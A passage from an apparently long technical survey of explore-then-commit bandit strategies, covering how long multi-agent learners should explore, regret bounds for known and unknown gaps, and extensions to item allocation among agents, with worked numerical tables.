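Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, works through a known-gap argument of this kind and identifies three drawbacks: the learner must know the horizon, it must know the gap, and the smallest gap determines how long every option is explored. The four joint actions with mean 0.3 illustrate the third drawback. They account for two thirds of the exploration loss, about 1,160 out of 1,743, although 50 trials would be enough to tell them from (3,3). The agents try them 581 times each only because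 (1,1) is hard to rule out. Dropping them early would require decisions based on the data, which fixed-length exploration does not allow.

### The price of a wrong length

The agents rarely know B or c exactly, so they may choose the wrong K. If they explore for x times the best length, the general bound is multiplied by (px + x^(−p))/(1 + p). The table shows this factor for p = 1/2 and p = 1, along with the corresponding factor for the known-gap plan in the example.

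| Actual length | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | Known gaps, running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| K*/4 | 1.42 | 2.13 | 11.7 |
| K*/2 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 3.1 |
| K* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2K* | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 4K* | 1.67 | 2.13 | 3.4 |

With p = 1/2, doubling the exploration length from K* raises the bound by 14 per cent and halving it raises the bound by 11 per cent, so agents can use a rough guess at the constants and lose little. Exploring too little is slightly better here than exploring too much by the same factor, because the exploitation part of the bound changes slowly with K.

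The known-gap plan is much more sensitive to exploring too little than to exploring too much. Halving exploration reduces the exploration part by about 870 but raises the exploitation part from 300 to about 5,480, because the chance of a mistake rises from 0.003 to its square root, 0.055. Doubling exploration adds 1,743 to the exploration part and removes almost all of the remaining risk. The actual regret is asymmetric in the same way. Halving exploration from the true optimum of 306 trials multiplies regret by about 2.3, while doubling it multiplies regret by about 1.6.

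Agents who overestimate the gap explore too little. Suppose they plan for a gap of 0.1, but the mean of (1,1) is 0.78 and the gap is only 0.02. After 581 trials of each joint action, they commit to (1,1) about one time in five, which adds about 4,000 to expected regret. The planned bound of 2,040 no longer applies, and the extra loss grows in proportion to the horizon. Agents who are unsure of the gap should therefore plan for a small one.

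### When small errors cost very little

In the analysis so far, an error of r in the estimates could increase regret by up to 2r in each exploitation round. In some problems the increase is closer to r², which gives p = 1 and total regret of order √T.

This happens when actions vary continuously and the payoff has a smooth peak. For example, suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and welfare is 0.8 − (x − 0.6)² − (y − 0.3)². They lose 0.02 per round if their estimate of the best point is off by 0.1 in each coordinate, but only 0.005 if it is off by 0.05. The slope is zero at a smooth peak, so a small error lowers the payoff by an amount proportional to the square of the error. Agents who know that welfare has this quadratic form have only a few numbers to estimate, so the position error shrinks like 1/√K and the loss like 1/K.

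Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008) proved a general version in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*. Each option is a point u in d-dimensional space, and its mean payoff is the inner product u·z, where z is an unknown vector. The learner explores with d fixed options whose payoffs together are enough to estimate every coordinate of z. It then computes the least-squares estimate ẑ and plays û, the option that would be best if ẑ were correct.

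The proof bounds the loss by a product of two distances. If u* is the truly best option, the loss is u*·z − û·z. Since û is best under the estimate, û·ẑ is at least u*·ẑ. Adding the difference û·ẑ − u*·ẑ to the loss therefore cannot lower it, and after rearrangement this gives

loss ≤ (ẑ − z)·(û − u*) ≤ |ẑ − z| · |û − u*|.

The first distance is the estimation error, and the second is how far that error moves the learner's choice. If the best option varies smoothly with z, the second distance is at most a constant times the first, so the loss is at most a constant times the squared error. For example, if the options form a unit circle, the best option points in the direction of z. Misjudging that direction by 0.1 radians, nearly 6 degrees, loses only 0.5 per cent of the best payoff.

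After K rounds of exploration, the expected squared error is at most of order d²/K. The regret bound K + B/K, with B of order d²T, is then smallest when K is of order d√T, which gives regret of the same order. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis reach the same rate by alternating d exploration rounds with exploitation runs of 1, 2, 3 and more rounds, so that each cycle adds about the same regret and T rounds contain at most about √(2T) cycles. They also prove that when the options form a unit sphere and T is at least d², no strategy can guarantee regret below 0.006·d√T. Separating exploration from exploitation therefore increases regret by at most a constant factor in that setting.

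The smoothness condition requires the boundary of the set of options to curve everywhere, as a sphere's or an ellipsoid's does. A square fails because the best option is usually a corner, and a slight change in z can make a different corner the best. The learner's choice then jumps, and the loss can be proportional to the error instead of its square.

A finite list of joint actions fails for the same reason. In the three-by-three example, the agents' choice can jump from (3,3) to (1,1). Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis warn that phased exploration may be ineffective in such cases.

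### Averaging over likely gaps

A √T length can still be right for a finite list if the aim is to do well on average over the problems the agents expect to meet. In *Test & Roll*, Feit and Berman (2018) study this for marketers who try two versions of a web page or advertisement on a sample of customers, then give everyone else the one that did better. They assume that responses are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and that each version's mean is drawn from the same normal prior distribution, with standard deviation σ.

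Under these assumptions, they found an exact formula for expected profit. With T customers and m in each test group, the extra profit over choosing at random is

(T − 2m)·σ²/√(π(σ² + s²/m)).

A bigger test makes the fraction larger but leaves fewer customers to benefit from it. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4σ²m² + 6s²m = s²T, and the positive solution is the best group size. For large T, this size is close to (s/2σ)√T. The equation implies that m is always below T/6, so the test never uses more than a third of the customers. Colton found the same limit for medical trials.

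The worst-case length grows faster, like T^(2/3), because a worst-case guarantee must hold even for the most damaging gap. That gap is about 1/√m, and the loss per round is about the same size. But under a smooth prior, the gap is that small only with probability proportional to 1/√m. Multiplying this probability by the loss gives an average loss proportional to 1/m, so p is 1 instead of 1/2.

Exploration should also last longer when the gap has a prior than when it is a single known value. For a known gap, the best length grows only like ln T, with the square of the gap in the denominator. Under a prior, there is some chance at any horizon that the gap is too small for the planned test to detect, and a longer horizon makes smaller gaps worth looking for.

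For website tests, Feit and Berman estimated the prior from 2,101 earlier experiments, which gave σ = 0.03 and s = 0.466 for clicks. With 100,000 visitors, the best test shows each version to 2,284 people. It picks the worse page 10 per cent of the time, mostly when the two pages are nearly equal, and loses an expected 157 clicks compared with knowing the better page from the start. The worst-case formula would use about 3,860 visitors per version and guarantee only that the loss stays below about 23,200 clicks. Much of that difference comes from the loose constants in the worst-case bound, but part of it comes from using the prior.

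A conventional significance test, designed to detect a 2 per cent improvement, would need 18,468 visitors per version and lose 633 clicks. The sample size depends on the noise and on the smallest effect worth detecting, but not on how many people will see the chosen page. Feit and Berman proved that the regret of such a test grows in proportion to T. In an online advertising example with a million customers, the conventional formula gave a sample size of 4.8 million people in each group, while the profit-maximising test needed 11,391.

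They also found that a test that is too large does less harm than one that is too small by the same number of people. This agrees with the p = 1 column of the table above, where doubling and halving the exploration phase do equal harm, although doubling adds twice as many rounds as halving removes.

All of this depends on the prior. If a company's new designs differ much less than its old ones did, its σ will be too large, which will make its tests too short.

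### When there are more unknowns than rounds

The best length also changes when the number of unknowns grows with the horizon. *High-dimensional Contextual Bandit Problem without Sparsity* (Komiyama and Imaizumi, 2023) studies a learner that sees a list of features for every option in each round. An option's mean payoff is a weighted sum of its features, and the number of unknown weights may exceed T or be infinite. After exploring, the learner commits to its estimated weights rather than a single option, and in each round plays the option with the highest predicted payoff.

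When there are more weights than observations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the exploration data perfectly, and the learner uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. Although fitting noise this closely usually makes predictions poor, they can still be accurate here if the variation in the features is concentrated in relatively few directions. Their accuracy depends on how quickly the variance falls from the strongest direction to the weaker ones.

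In one of Komiyama and Imaizumi's two main examples, the number of features grows like T^c and the variance in the k-th direction falls like k^(−b). The prediction error is of order √(T^q/m), where q = c(1 − b). The error still shrinks like 1/√K, so p is still 1/2, but B is now of order T^(1 + q/2). The general formula then gives an exploration length and a regret that both grow like T^((2+q)/3), the rate they derived. With b = 1/2 and c = 3/2, the exponent is 11/12. Leaving out constants, a million rounds would require about 316,000 rounds of exploration, compared with 10,000 at the usual T^(2/3) rate.

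The other example replaces q with a number a between 0 and 1 and adds an error term of order T^(−a/2) that does not shrink with more exploration. This term contributes T^(1−a/2) to regret however long the learner explores. Regret therefore grows at the larger of the two rates T^((2+a)/3) and T^(1−a/2). The larger exponent is smallest at a = 0.4, where both equal 0.8.

Komiyama and Imaizumi showed that these rates, unlike some of the constants above, don't result from a loose proof. They constructed a problem with three options. One is usually far better or far worse than the other two, so exploring at random adds a constant amount of regret per round. The other two differ by about as much as the estimation error, so the learner often confuses them after exploring. For any exploration length, regret on this problem reaches the same order as these rates, up to logarithmic factors, with positive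 probability.

The best length depends on how fast the variances fall, which the learner seldom knows. Komiyama and Imaizumi therefore have it estimate the rate of decline while exploring and stop exploring once the number of exploration rounds reaches T times the estimated error. Regret then grows at a rate arbitrarily close to that of the best fixed length. The stopping rule uses only the features, so a lucky run of payoffs cannot end exploration early. In simulations with 200 features and either 500 or 1,000 rounds, this method had lower regret than three established alternatives in the three settings where the theory predicts that perfect fitting works. In a fourth setting, where it does not, the method did about as well as a standard fully sequential strategy.

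## How much is lost by committing instead of learning throughout?

Agents who commit stop using what they observe, while a fully sequential strategy keeps learning until the last round. Garivier and colleagues worked out what this difference costs in the simplest setting: two actions whose payoffs follow normal distributions with variance 1, and a known horizon. Over long horizons, the lowest regret that a type of strategy can achieve is close to C · ln(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gap. The constant C depends on the type of strategy and on whether the agents know the size of the gap. (They never know which action is better.)

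| | Fixed-length exploration | Explore-then-commit with a data-dependent stopping time | Fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known gap** | 4 (276) | 1 (69) | 1/2 (35) |
| **Unknown gap** | none | 4 (276) | 2 (138) |

The numbers in parentheses are C · ln(T)/Δ for a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds. Garivier and colleagues proved that no strategy of the given type can have a smaller constant C, and they found strategies that achieve each constant. The comparison covers only strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T for every pair of means. This excludes strategies such as always playing action 1, which has zero regret whenever action 1 is better.

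Committing doubles regret in both rows. Fixing the length in advance multiplies regret by a further factor of four when the gap is known. When the gap is unknown, no fixed length achieves regret of order ln T for every gap, because a length that suits one gap is too short for a much smaller one. Trying each action (ln T)² times would be enough for any gap once T is large enough, but regret would then grow like (ln T)².

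### The best fixed length, and what happens below it

For two actions, each tried m times, the exact split of regret derived earlier becomes

R(T) = Δ · [m + (T − 2m) · P(the worse action has the higher average)].

For normal payoffs, this probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −Δ√(m/2). With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the best m is about 698. Exploration then adds 140 to regret and exploitation adds 19, for a total of about 158, well below the 276 in the table. The formula C · ln(T)/Δ describes how regret grows over very long horizons, and Garivier and colleagues point out that the regret of the best fixed length falls further below it as T increases.

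Over long horizons, the best m approaches 4 ln(T)/Δ². Garivier and colleagues proved that if m is at most a fraction 1 − ε of this length, regret grows at least as fast as T^ε, up to logarithmic factors. Exploring for half this length therefore gives regret of order √T instead of ln T.

Exploring for only half of 4 ln(T)/Δ² trials carries a penalty only at long horizons. At a million rounds, half is 691 trials, which is almost exactly the best length. At a trillion rounds, half is 1,382 trials, and mistakes add about 14,700 to the regret. The best length at that horizon is 2,026 trials, with a total regret of about 425.

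### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

When the gap Δ is known, the agents only have to test whether action 1 or action 2 is better by Δ. Garivier and colleagues use Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The agents alternate between the two actions and keep a running sum S of action 1's payoff minus action 2's. The data are exp(ΔS) times as likely under the hypothesis that action 1 is better as under the hypothesis that action 2 is. The agents stop as soon as the data are TΔ² times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, which happens when S reaches ±ln(TΔ²)/Δ.

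In the numerical example, exploration stops when one hypothesis makes the data 40,000 times as likely as the other. This requires S to reach at least 53 in absolute value. S moves by an average of 0.2 per pair of trials, so exploration takes about 265 pairs and loses 53.

Suppose action 1 is better. Then exp(−ΔS) starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 after every pair of trials. The agents choose wrongly only if exp(−ΔS) reaches TΔ², which happens with probability at most 1/(TΔ²). A wrong choice adds at most TΔ to regret, so on average mistakes add at most 1/Δ, or 5 in the example. Total regret is about 58, compared with 158 for the best fixed length.

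A fixed test wastes trials because it has to be long enough for unlucky runs. After 698 pairs, a typical run has S near 140, which makes the right hypothesis about a trillion times as likely as the wrong one. The factor of four arises because, over long horizons, the logarithm of this ratio is about 4 ln T at the end of a typical fixed test, whereas ln T would be enough.

If the gap is unknown, the agents can stop exploring once the two averages differ by a margin that shrinks as the trials accumulate. Garivier and colleagues use the margin √(4 ln(T/2m)/m). This gives the constant 4, the same as for a fixed exploration length with a known gap, so the benefit of choosing the stopping time from the data exactly offsets the loss from not knowing the gap.

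### Where the remaining factor of two comes from

The lower bounds use a change-of-measure argument, which compares how a strategy behaves in two worlds. Action 1 is better by Δ in the true world, and action 2 is better in the alternative. A good strategy must play action 2 rarely in the true world and almost always in the alternative, so the payoffs it uses to choose actions must be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

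Evidence here is the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two worlds. If an action's mean differs by d between them, each play adds d²/2. Garivier and colleagues show that the total must reach about ln T before the strategy commits to how it will play the remaining rounds. The argument works for any alternative world and is most useful for the one that is hardest to detect.

A fully sequential strategy plays action 1 in nearly every round, so any change in that action's mean would soon be detectable from its payoffs. The hardest alternative to detect therefore changes only action 2's mean. Explore-then-commit uses only the payoffs from exploration, when it plays both actions equally often. An alternative that changes both means moderately is then harder to detect than one that makes a larger change to action 2's mean alone.

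| | Hardest alternative | Evidence gained | Regret needed to reach ln T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known gap, fully sequential | Action 2 rises by 2Δ | 2Δ² per play of action 2 | ln(T)/(2Δ) |
| Known gap, explore-then-commit | The two means swap | Δ² per pair of plays | ln(T)/Δ |
| Unknown gap, fully sequential | Action 2 rises by just over Δ | Δ²/2 per play of action 2 | 2 ln(T)/Δ |
| Unknown gap, explore-then-commit | Both means move just past their midpoint | Δ²/4 per pair of plays | 4 ln(T)/Δ |

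Playing the better action adds no regret, so a fully sequential strategy can play it often enough to estimate its mean accurately. When the strategy tests the other action, only that action's average is noisy. Explore-then-commit compares two equally noisy averages, whose difference has twice the variance, so the agents need twice as many plays of the worse action.

### The worst case over all gaps

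The T^(2/3) rate of the previous section comes from fixing the exploration length without knowing the gap Δ, not from exploring first. For two actions, Garivier and colleagues proved that their data-dependent strategy for unknown gaps has regret of at most 32√T + 2Δ, whatever the actions' mean rewards. If the gap is known, even a fixed length keeps regret below 2.04√T + Δ.

When T is a million and the agents know only that the gap is at most 1, the fixed length with the best worst-case guarantee is about 3,900 trials of each action. If the gap is 1, the agents lose about 3,900 during exploration, although a few dozen trials would have been enough to identify the better action. If the gap is 0.017, they choose the worse action in more than a fifth of runs, and their average loss is again about 3,900.

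A data-dependent rule avoids both losses because it explores for a long time only when the gap between the actions is small. With a gap of 1, it stops after about 38 trials of each action. With a gap of 0.017, it typically continues for about 36,000 trials of each, but each trial of the worse action loses only 0.017, so the total loss from exploring is about 600.

With three or more actions, agents must both stop exploring at the right time and drop poor actions along the way to keep the √T rate. Suppose two actions are nearly equal and a third is much worse. If agents keep trying all three equally often until they can separate the top two, they lose a constant amount per round in the meantime, and their total loss again grows at the T^(2/3) rate.

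The rate can also return for a different reason, when payoffs change at the moment of commitment. Jiang, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Experimentation and Commitment under Reward Shifts*, give the example of an online platform that tests interface designs before a privacy law takes effect. The best design under the new law may earn much less under the old one, so testing it can be expensive even if it is only slightly better than the other designs once the law takes effect.

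Jiang and colleagues study a model in which the date of commitment is fixed. With N options and L rounds after that date, the worst-case regret is of order N^(1/3) · L^(2/3), up to logarithms, unless one of the two phases is very short. They proved that no strategy can improve on this rate, even by adjusting the number of test rounds reserved for the later choice as data arrive. Fixing that number in advance is enough to achieve the rate.

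### Simulations and short horizons

Garivier and colleagues also simulated their five strategies with a gap of 1/5, repeating the experiment 400,000 times. Over long horizons, regret grew like ln T, at roughly the predicted rates and in the predicted order.

The order was different over short horizons. The explore-then-commit strategy for unknown gaps did very well, and the other strategies, even those given the gap, overtook it only once TΔ² was much larger than 10. For a gap of 1/5, TΔ² reaches 10 at 250 rounds.

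Later work also suggests that asymptotic constants may predict regret poorly at realistic horizons. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, breaks lower-bound proofs of this kind into steps and measures how much each one weakens the bound. The step that adds up the evidence is exact, but the later steps are not. On data such as movie ratings, asymptotically optimal strategies had regret below the lower bound at every horizon tested, which is possible because the bound applies only as T goes to infinity. The factor of two is therefore reliable for very long horizons but at best a rough guide for a few thousand rounds.

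### Committing without the factor of two

The lower bound for explore-then-commit assumes a single exploration phase in which the agents try both actions equally often. Garivier and colleagues acknowledge that some such assumption is necessary, because otherwise a fully sequential strategy that never stops "exploring" would formally count as explore-then-commit. Two later methods match the constant for fully sequential strategies, each by relaxing one part of the assumption.

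Jin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Double Explore-then-Commit*, use two rounds of each phase:

1. Try both actions equally often for a short time.
2. Play the one with the higher average until its mean is almost certain.
3. Play only the other action, until its average is clearly higher or lower than that of the first.
4. Play the winner for the rest of the horizon.

The first exploration phase can be short because the first commitment is temporary. If the agents pick the wrong action in step 2, they repeat it for at most on the order of (ln T)² rounds, and they can correct the mistake in step 3. By then they know the mean of one action very accurately, so only their estimate of the other mean is noisy. This halves the constant, from 1 to 1/2 when the gap is known and from 4 to 2 when it is unknown.

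The drawback is that the loss includes smaller terms that shrink only slowly relative to ln T. With a known gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the recommended settings require 448 trials of each action in step 1. That step alone loses about 90, more than the 58 that the sequential probability ratio test loses in total. Another version combines the constant 2 with a worst-case regret of order √T, but in its proof step 2 can last for (ln T)¹⁰ plays, which is about 250 billion when T is a million.

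*Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (Zhang and Ying, 2023) keeps a single commitment but changes how the agents explore. The agents add a margin to each action's average and always play the action with the highest total. The margin shrinks as they play the action more. This is UCB (upper confidence bound), the standard fully sequential strategy, with a slightly wider margin. When exploration ends, the agents subtract the margin instead and commit to the action with the highest result, so they are unlikely to choose an action whose high average comes from only a few trials.

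The standard margin is too narrow to guarantee that the chance of a wrong commitment is at most of order 1/T, but a much wider margin would require too much exploration.

If the agents know a lower bound on the gap, they can decide in advance to commit after a number of rounds proportional to ln T. Otherwise they commit once they have played one action slightly more than ln T times as often as any other, which takes on the order of (ln T)² rounds. Regret has the constant 2 in both cases. Zhang and Ying also proved that with a data-dependent stopping time, a strategy with regret this close to optimal needs at least order (ln T)^1.5 rounds before committing. It is not known whether the true exponent is closer to 1.5 or 2.

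In simulations with means of 0.7 and 0.2, normal noise and a million rounds, both versions stopped exploring after about 1,000 rounds. The version with the fixed stopping time ended with about 20 per cent less regret than standard UCB, which kept trying the worse action occasionally. Double explore-then-commit and the single-commitment strategy for unknown gaps both had high regret. So at this horizon, a strategy that commits can beat one that never does, even though both have the same constant.

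### What early commitment is worth

The regret agents save by learning throughout may be small compared with other costs. With an unknown gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the asymptotic regret is 276 for explore-then-commit and 138 for fully sequential play. If keeping both options available costs more than about 0.00014 per round, committing early is worth the extra regret. A company that maintains two versions of a website could easily spend more than that.

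Agents can also choose a point between the two extremes. In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) study experimenters who want both low regret and an early end to the experiment. The main decision is what share β of the exploration rounds to spend on the best action. With two actions, each exploration round adds evidence of β(1 − β)Δ²/2 on average, and exploration must continue until the total reaches about ln T. It therefore lasts about 2 ln(T)/(β(1 − β)Δ²) rounds, and regret is about 2 ln(T)/(βΔ).

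| Share of exploration on the better action | Exploration rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 276 |
| 0.7 | 3,300 | 197 |
| 0.9 | 7,700 | 154 |
| 0.99 | 69,800 | 140 |

The table again uses a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds. The first row is explore-then-commit with equal exploration. Regret approaches the fully sequential figure of 138 as the share approaches 1. Raising the share from 0.5 to 0.9 removes almost nine tenths of the extra regret, while exploration still takes up less than 1 per cent of the horizon. Removing the last few units of regret takes much longer exploration.

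The agents do not know which action is better, so they cannot set this share directly. Qin and Russo recommend top-two Thompson sampling. In each round, the experimenter draws a possible mean for each option from current beliefs about that option and calls the option with the highest draw the leader. The experimenter then repeats the draws until a different option has the highest draw, and calls that option the challenger. The experimenter plays the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise.

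Qin and Russo proved that, for any number of options and any β of at least 1/3, the best division of trials keeps regret to at most 1/β times the minimum and exploration to at most 1/(1 − β) times the shortest possible length. With β = 1/2, both are at most doubled. These results assume the population is large enough for a correct choice to matter far more than losses during the experiment. In a small population, or with nearly equal options, committing quickly may be better despite the higher risk of error.

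Reaching the minimum regret exactly requires a disproportionately long experiment. In *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, Yang, Tan and Jin (2024) study agents who must name the best option with an error probability of at most δ. They prove that any strategy with the lowest possible regret needs an average number of rounds that grows faster than ln(1/δ). Playing the best option adds no regret, so such a strategy gathers evidence by playing it very often, but the extra plays provide less and less information about how the other options compare. Zhang and Ying's stopping time of order ln T is consistent with this result because their agents know a lower bound on the gap.

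Sometimes agents cannot learn continuously, as in clinical trials whose results arrive in batches. UCB needs the latest result before every decision. Jin and colleagues showed that a version of double explore-then-commit reaches the optimal constant with an expected number of batches that does not grow with the horizon. Committing can also help a group, because agents who see different payoffs may fail to coordinate if each keeps adjusting its play.

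### More than two joint actions

Trying both actions equally often is the most efficient way to compare two equally noisy actions, but equal trials are inefficient when there are more joint actions. Garivier and colleagues consider a better rule, which divides the trials so as to identify the best joint action soonest and then commits to it. If all the other joint actions fall short of the best by the same amount, this rule loses at most 1 + 1/√(N − 1) times as much as fully sequential play, where N is the number of joint actions. That is at most 35 per cent more for nine joint actions and 10 per cent more for 101. They conjecture that the worst case is still a factor of two, which occurs when the best two joint actions are far better than the rest.

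The three-by-three example shows how much the method of exploration matters. Suppose its payoffs have normal noise with variance 1, and the agents play a million rounds without knowing the gaps. The figures are again asymptotic approximations.

| Strategy | Regret | With T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Try all nine equally until the best is clear, then commit | 1,200 ln T | 16,600 |
| Try all nine in turn, dropping each once it is clearly worse | 112 ln T | 1,550 |
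| Explore in the most efficient proportions, then commit | 77 ln T | 1,070 |
| Learn throughout | 56 ln T | 770 |

The first strategy tries every joint action about 5,500 times because (1,1) is so close to (3,3). It loses 15,800 compared with learning throughout, but only about 300 of that comes from committing. The rest comes from exploring poor joint actions too often.

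## How does the cost of exploring grow with the number of agents?

The number of joint actions, N, is the product of the agents' action counts, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three actions each, six agents have 729 joint actions and seven have 2,187. The explore-first bound that Slivkins proves grows like N^(1/3)·T^(2/3), ignoring a logarithmic factor, so each extra agent with three actions multiplies the bound by 3^(1/3), or about 1.44.

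*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives this bound with the same constants as the earlier section on exploration length and an extra 1/T term, which is negligible. The table shows the results of minimising the bound for a million rounds. The last column gives the horizon beyond which the minimised bound is smaller than the horizon.

| Agents | Joint actions | Best exploration length | Regret bound | Horizon needed |
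|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 62,900 | 188,700 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 130,800 | 392,400 | 47,000 |
| 6 | 729 | 272,100 | 816,300 | 518,000 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 392,400 | 1,177,000 | 1.7 million |
| 10 | 59,049 | over a million | none | 57 million |

Since regret cannot exceed T, the bound is informative for six agents but not for seven. Better constants raise this limit only slightly. Halving the margin of error, as in the earlier comparison, lowers the bound for seven agents to about 746,000, but the bound for eight is still above a million.

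Even if the seven agents know that every gap is at least 0.1, they would need 1.5 million rounds of exploration. The earlier planning method requires about 691 trials of each joint action. This number hardly depends on N, so the exploration length grows in proportion to N.

Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. If one joint action always gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0, the agents can find the good one only by playing it, so on average they try about half of the joint actions. Thirteen agents have 1.6 million joint actions, too many to try each one even once in a million rounds. *The Price of Decentralization in Top-$K$ Arm Identification* draws the same conclusion for agents who want to find the several best joint actions. Large groups can learn quickly only if the rewards are structured so that one trial gives information about many joint actions.

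### Payoffs that add up over small groups

*Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling for Bandit Applications with Sparse Neighbourhood Structures* (2019) assumes the total payoff is a sum of parts, each depending on only a small group of agents. Every group receives its own payoff in each round. *Finite-Time Frequentist Regret Bounds of Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling on Sparse Hypergraphs* (2023) gives an example with seven agents and three overlapping groups: agents 1, 2 and 6; agents 2, 3 and 4; and agents 5, 6 and 7.

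With three actions per agent, each group has 27 combinations, and the agents can test every group's combinations in the same 27 rounds. Agents 1, 2 and 6 go through their 27 combinations while agents 3 and 5 copy agent 1, agent 4 copies agent 6, and agent 7 copies agent 2. If each group's payoff is between 0 and 1/3, the explore-first bound is the same as for 27 joint actions. For a million rounds, the bound falls from 1,177,000 to 272,000.

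If the agents saw only the total, they would have to work out the group payoffs by comparing different joint actions. The three group tables contain 75 independent unknowns, so the agents would need at least 75 different joint actions, still far fewer than 2,187. This reduction depends on the groups being small, because a group of g agents has 3^g combinations.

### Dividing items among agents

In Pokhriyal, Jain and Aggarwal's welfare problem, where, as noted earlier, the optimiser magnifies estimation errors, n agents instead divide I indivisible items among themselves in each round. Each agent has a value for every bundle of items, and welfare is the sum of the agents' values for the bundles they receive. Each item can go to any agent, so there are n^I possible divisions, each of which is a joint action.

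An extra item never lowers an agent's value, but it adds less to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle contained in it. Functions with this second property, diminishing returns, are called submodular. Pokhriyal and colleagues use the continuous greedy algorithm as their approximate optimiser. Jan Vondrák published it in 2008 for the case where values are known. The algorithm works with the probability that each agent receives each item.

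1. Set all the probabilities to zero.
2. For every agent and item, draw random bundles from the current probabilities and average how much the item would add to the agent's bundle.
3. For each item, find the agent to whom it would add most, and raise that agent's probability of getting it by a small step λ.
4. After 1/λ repetitions, when each item's probabilities add up to 1, convert them into an actual division with almost no loss of expected welfare.

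Because returns diminish, each repetition closes at least about a fraction λ of the gap to the best welfare. Giving the agents their bundles from the best division, on top of what they already have, would raise welfare to at least the best possible. The items' separate gains add up to at least their joint gain, so choosing the largest gain for each item makes enough progress. After 1/λ repetitions, at most about (1 − λ)^(1/λ) of the original gap remains, which is close to 1/e, or 37 per cent.

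Agents who do not know the values can run the same algorithm on averages of noisy payoffs. Whenever it asks for the value of a division, they play that division m times and report the average. Three parameters describe how well this works:

- α is the share of the best welfare that the algorithm guarantees with exact values, here 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.
- δ is the welfare lost per unit of error in the values, here 4nI + 2n.
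- η is the number of values the algorithm asks for, here (nI)^8.

The guarantee requires every reported value to be within 1/(nI)² of the truth. Pokhriyal and colleagues measure regret against α times the best welfare. When the estimates are accurate, this regret is at most

ηm + T · δ · C · √(ln T/(2m)).

The first term accounts for the agents playing each of the η requested divisions m times. The second is the error times δ, added in every round. C is 1 if the agents average the total payoff directly, and n if they average each agent's value separately and add the results.

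The paper is inconsistent about which of these applies. Its model lets the agents see only the total, but its algorithm records every agent's value. The total is enough, because the agents can measure one agent's value for a bundle by giving that agent the bundle and everyone else nothing.

The minimisation from the earlier section on exploration length gives

m* = (TδC/(2η) · √(ln T/2))^(2/3),

and the bound is then 3ηm*, which is of order δ^(2/3) η^(1/3) C^(2/3) T^(2/3) (ln T)^(1/3). Regret grows like T^(2/3), as it does when agents try every joint action, but n^I no longer appears. A polynomial in n and I takes its place.

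### Is the polynomial small enough?

The polynomial is very large, at (nI)^8 random bundles in total. Pokhriyal and colleagues set λ = 1/(nI)², which requires (nI)² repetitions. Each repetition covers nI agent-item pairs, and they allow (nI)^5 random bundles per pair, which they call conservative.

Two agents with ten items would need 20^8, or 25.6 billion, values, although there are only 1,024 ways to divide the items. Listing all 2^I divisions of I items requires fewer values for up to 54 items, where 2^54 is 1.80 × 10^16 and 108^8 is 1.85 × 10^16. It requires more from 55 items, where 2^55 is 3.6 × 10^16 and 110^8 is 2.1 × 10^16. With that many items, trying everything once at one division per second would take hundreds of millions of years with either method.

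Comparing the methods only by their number of values makes the approximate algorithm look better than it is, because that algorithm also magnifies errors more. Listing every division fits the same formula with α = 1, δ = 2 and η = 2^I. With C = 1 for both methods, listing has the smaller regret bound for up to 74 items.

The two bounds also measure regret against different benchmarks. The bound for listing uses the welfare of the best division, while the bound for the approximate algorithm uses only 63 per cent of that welfare. If the best division is worth 0.9 per round, agents who earn 0.57 per round have no regret against the second benchmark, but their regret against the first is about 330,000 over a million rounds.

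With many agents, a simpler way to save trials is to learn each agent's value for each bundle instead of the total value of each division. Each agent's value depends only on its own bundle, so there are at most n(2^I − 1) values to learn. Ten agents and ten items give 10,230 values, compared with 10 billion divisions and an η of 10^16. With ten items, adding an agent adds 1,023 values instead of multiplying the number of divisions. Errors in up to ten values add up in a division's total, so each value needs more trials, and the agents still have to compute the best division from their estimates.

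The theorem therefore establishes the growth rate in T but gives no practical exploration length. Pokhriyal and colleagues list reducing the number of requested values as future work.

### Fewer trials and a faster rate

The method of running an offline algorithm on averages comes from *A Framework for Adapting Offline Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2023), which covers a single learner. The method works with any algorithm that tolerates small errors, so the agents can choose one that needs fewer values.

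Nie, Aggarwal and Quinn (2024), in *Stochastic k-Submodular Bandits with Full Bandit Feedback*, adapt an algorithm that goes through the items only once. The algorithm was designed for problems such as assigning one of k types of content to each user of a social network, but it also applies to dividing items among k agents, because that problem has the same form and the welfare function above meets the algorithm's conditions. For each item, the learner measures how much the item would add to each agent's current bundle, then assigns it at random, favouring agents with larger gains. With two agents, measured gains of 0.3 and 0.1 give probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. Noise can make a measured gain negative, so Nie and colleagues replace negative gains with zero to keep the probabilities valid.

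This method needs only kI values, which is 20 for two agents and ten items. It guarantees k/(2k − 1) of the best welfare, which is two thirds for two agents (better than 63 per cent) and 60 per cent for three. But δ is 15I for two agents, so the values must be accurate. By the same formula as before, its regret bound is smaller than that of listing every division once there are at least 20 items, instead of 75.

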